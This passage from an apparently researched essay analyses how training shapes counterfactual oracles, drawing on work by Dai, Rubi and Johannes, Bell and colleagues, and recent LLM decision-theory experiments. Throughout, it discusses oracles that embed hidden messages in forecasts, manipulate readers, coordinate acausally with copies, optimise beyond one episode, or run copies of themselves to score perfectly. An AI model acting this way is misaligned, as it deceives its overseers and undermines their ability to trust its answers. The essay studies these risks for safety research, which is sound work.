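Other algorithms are less sensitive to the zeros. In supervised learning, an error fixed at zero gives no direction in which to adjust the network, so it has the same effect as skipping the update. Reinforcement learning algorithms try out answers and make the better-rewarded ones more likely. Some of them compare each reward with a running average, so they do react to the zeros, but the adjustments cancel on average and mostly add noise.

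Skipping updates also changes the training goal. Dai describes the intended goal as minimising the error in the current episode, given that the episode is selected for training. An oracle with this goal has no reason to make erasures more or less frequent, whereas the zero reward gave it one. But skipping updates does not settle what the oracle should do if it becomes certain that people will read its answer. The builders have to hope that it will keep answering as it does in scored episodes.

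If erasures are very rare, an oracle that starts untrained would also give real readers nearly random answers for a long time. The builders can avoid this by training it on old questions first, then using random selection to keep it up to date.

### Different oracles with the same score

Rubi and Johannes hope that training on historical data will produce a causal oracle by default, because the network's predictions can't affect the outcomes in that data. But they concede that a smart acausal oracle would give the same answers on that data and behave differently only where it had something to gain.

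In the repeated-question example, no message written today can control a share price from 2019, so the probability q is zero and both kinds of oracle prefer a score of 0.800 to 0.799. They give the same answers and have the same error, so more training of this kind won't distinguish between them.

The score also doesn't determine what the oracle is trying to achieve. Rubi and Johannes describe one oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all the predictions it will ever make, and another that minimises its total error. A rapid stream of easy questions would best serve the first goal, while getting no more questions would best serve the second. Both oracles could fit the training data perfectly.

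A more hopeful possibility is an oracle that reports its estimate without maximising anything. Under a proper scoring rule, it would give the same answers in training as an oracle that maximises its score. Rubi and Johannes think training may favour the truthful oracle because it is simpler. Both oracles have to form an estimate, but only the maximiser has to work out which report would score best. Suppose a forecast of 80% for some event would be accurate if people read it, and so would a forecast of 30%. The maximiser reports 80%, because the event is then more predictable, while the truthful oracle has no preference between the two. The truthful oracle would also have no reason to send hidden messages, whatever its decision theory. But the argument that training may favour it depends on a guess about which computation is simpler for a network to learn.

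Random selection provides evidence that old questions can't, because the scored episodes come from the oracle's actual use. If acausal reasoning affects the oracle's answers there, those effects also appear in training. Whether training then discourages such reasoning depends on what the algorithm compares.

### Comparing answers or comparing policies

The table applies the scores from the earlier examples to four kinds of training data. The functional oracle's answers are for the case where q is above 0.5% and the two copies run the same algorithm.

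| Scored episodes | Causal oracle | Functional oracle | Answer that scores better if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions with known outcomes | honest | honest | honest, by 0.001 |
| New questions after many earlier answers | honest | message | honest, by at most 0.001 |
| Two copies that have both been honest | honest | message | honest, by 0.001 |
| Two copies that have both added messages | message | message | message, by 0.990 |

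In the second row, a functional oracle adds messages even though each one makes its present score slightly worse. Training that favours better-scoring answers should gradually remove this habit, but the pressure is weak. If scores vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 10,000 scored answers has a standard error of 0.001, which is as large as the message's effect on the score. Collecting that many scores takes a million questions when ε is 1%. If the message does not reduce accuracy, there is no training pressure against it.

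The last row is worse because a message there does score better. Whether training encourages the message depends on the type of learning. Supervised learning calculates how the error would change if the answer changed and the label stayed fixed, so it ignores any real effect of the answer on the label. Reinforcement learning credits an answer with everything that followed from it. If a later AI reads the scorer's record and rewards a message with a perfect score, reinforcement learning makes the message more likely. Under supervised learning, the error would be zero and the network wouldn't change, so training wouldn't teach the oracle to add the message, but it wouldn't remove the message either.

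Training is more complicated when the outcome depends on what other people expect of the oracle. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this for learners that estimate each action's reward and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing earns 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing earns 15 if the predictor expected one-boxing and 5 otherwise. Two-boxing earns 5 more whichever prediction was made, yet an agent who always one-boxes earns 10 and one who always two-boxes earns 5.

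Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that each action the learner takes is the best one given that it follows that policy. In their problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner ends up with 5 and behaves like a causal agent, although nobody gave it a decision theory.

The same result applies to the company whose hidden forecast people try to guess. The updateless oracle's exaggerated forecast of 12.75 scores about 65 under the rule S_g. But if people expect 12.75, the profit is only about 8.93, so reporting 8.93 would score better. The learner therefore can't settle on 12.75, but it can settle on the causal oracle's answer of 7.29, which scores only about 53. This no longer holds if people run an exact copy that reproduces each answer the learner tries. A higher forecast would then raise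 the profit in the same episode, and the learner could climb to 12.75.

A ratifiable policy can still be dangerous. Bell and colleagues note that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair is an equilibrium. For two oracles that share a policy, mutual honesty and mutual manipulation are both ratifiable. If messages always worked, training could shift the oracles from honesty to manipulation once exploration alone led each to add a message to more than about 0.1% of its answers. Such a shift is unlikely because random exploration would hardly ever produce a message that works.

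Bell and colleagues' result also has limits. Some learners never settle on a policy, and with less exploration the condition is weak enough to allow one-boxing. They did not study policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use for language models. They also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, usually end up with the policy prescribed by evidential decision theory.

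### Does training favour oracles that care about one episode?

In the comments on Dai's post, a forum user named Ofer made a related argument about whether training would make an oracle care only about its current episode. Ofer imagined an algorithm that randomises all a network's parameters whenever it fails an episode's goal, and otherwise leaves the network alone. If a network that succeeds in every future episode exists, the algorithm should eventually find it. A network that used today's answer to make tomorrow's question easier would last longer without being randomised than an honest one. Ofer concluded that an algorithm that appears episodic might therefore select for networks that care about future episodes.

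Dai objected that this doesn't seem to apply to online gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network slightly after each scored answer. Each adjustment depends only on that episode's error, so it should move the network away from parameters that accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. Ofer withdrew the claim about common algorithms in November 2019, crediting Abram Demski with showing him the mistake. He still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole networks based on their performance.

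Christiano answered that Ofer's algorithm isn't episodic, since it optimises total performance and ignores where episodes begin and end. Dai had needed to work through the algorithm to see this, and asked for a quicker test. Christiano knew of no mechanical one, but suggested asking whether a policy with some property is more likely to come out of the training because it has that property. Under Ofer's algorithm, a policy must do well in future episodes to last, so the answer is yes for that property. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward within each episode.

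Hubinger called the danger "non-myopia" and described two ways it could arise. Builders might select networks by their performance over many episodes, as in population-based training, which would reward non-myopia directly. Or ordinary training might produce it, if networks that optimize for future episodes are simpler or easier to find. Dai first wondered whether such networks could be stable stopping points for gradient descent. He then argued that a network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it optimizes, and that training would keep reducing them until the network optimized for only one episode.

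Hubinger disagreed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent discounts later rewards within an episode, but training doesn't determine how it values rewards after the episode ends. He thought that if the agent's actions can affect later episodes, the natural generalisation is to apply the same discount to rewards in those episodes too. Dai replied that a supervised oracle gives one answer per episode, so it has no series of steps from which to learn such a discount.

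Dai's argument is stronger for an oracle trained by supervised learning on single answers, while Hubinger's is stronger for an oracle made from a system that has already learned to pursue goals over many steps. Neither argument settles which decision theory the oracle will use, since an updateless oracle that cares only about one episode can still benefit from its policy in earlier ones. But Dai's reasoning about gradients applies to those benefits too. The adjustment after question 500 takes the effects of the previous 499 answers as given, so it reflects only how much adding another message lowers the oracle's score.

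Ofer also raised the possibility that an oracle that cares only about its current error might arrange for many copies of itself to run where they are sure to score perfectly, so that it is probably one of them. This involves the same uncertainty about position as in the discussion of AFDT, but without any concern for later episodes. Training would penalise the behaviour if it appeared in scored episodes, but an oracle might reason this way for the first time only when it had the means to act on it.

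### What current language models do

Builders today would probably start from a large language model, whose training data includes a great deal of writing about decision theory. Habits from that earlier training could determine how the model behaves in situations that its training as an oracle never covered.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. The stated similarity ranged from 0% to 100%, and each model made every decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

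Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The 70% figure comes from ten samples, so its standard error is about 14 percentage points.

Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the players' written reasoning, which mostly appealed to self-interest and rarely to the welfare of both players. As the stated similarity rose, the players increasingly treated the other player's choice as correlated with their own. This resembles the reasoning that would lead two oracles into a deal, but some models were careless about the evidence for the correlation. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise,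 and three models cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

Other work measures models' stated views on decision theory. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published DTBench, a question set that includes 130 questions on which a model's answer can match causal theory, evidential theory, both or neither. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld's group with first finding that answers from more capable models are more favourable to evidential theory, and report that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7.

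That trend shows little about updateless reasoning. Cooper sorted 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Evidential, updateless evidential and functional theory all give the same answer on 13 of them, and only two of the questions distinguish ordinary evidential theory from the other two theories. More direct questions give a clearer result. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers.

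The main experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether training can change such views. It used reinforcement learning to train Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Mutual cooperation earned 1 point each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. In each training step, the model answered every prompt 16 times. The algorithm scored each answer by its average result against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

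If eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator's grade is about −0.07 and a defector's about 1.07, so training favours defection. If all 16 cooperate, each gets 1, and if all defect, each gets 0. In both cases every grade equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing. The algorithm never compares a group of cooperators with a group of defectors, a comparison that would favour cooperation. It evaluates each action against a fixed background, as in Bell and colleagues' analysis.

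After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The model said it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in 18 of 20 answers, compared with none before. Training on choices had changed its answers to abstract questions. The research note cautions that the set-up was very simplified, that pressure in realistic training may be much weaker, and that developers might easily override the effect.

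### From stated views to an oracle's conduct

A model that endorses functional decision theory may not follow it when forecasting a share price. The model could be repeating what it has read, and its answer can change with the wording of the question. After training, Kimi usually called cooperation with a copy irrational, but it never did so in 20 answers when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. The choices Kundu and colleagues recorded are closer to actual behaviour, but the models were playing described games, and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't show whether an agent is evidential or updateless. The card draw could show this, because only an updateless agent pays after seeing the payer's card.

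A model's stated views do show that it has the idea of acausal cooperation available. An oracle built on a model that can explain the idea wouldn't have to discover it during training, so it's less safe to assume that the oracle is too simple to consider such a deal.

None of these experiments trained a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation did, but its small network had no way to manipulate anyone. Experimenters could test the question directly by training a modern model to forecast, updating it only on the random 1% of its answers that go unread, and letting the last digits of each forecast that is read make other episodes easier to predict. They could then vary whether the digits made earlier episodes, later episodes or a copy's episodes easier, and check whether the model gave up accuracy to use them. To separate a learned habit from acausal reasoning, they would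 have to introduce some of these opportunities only after training ended.
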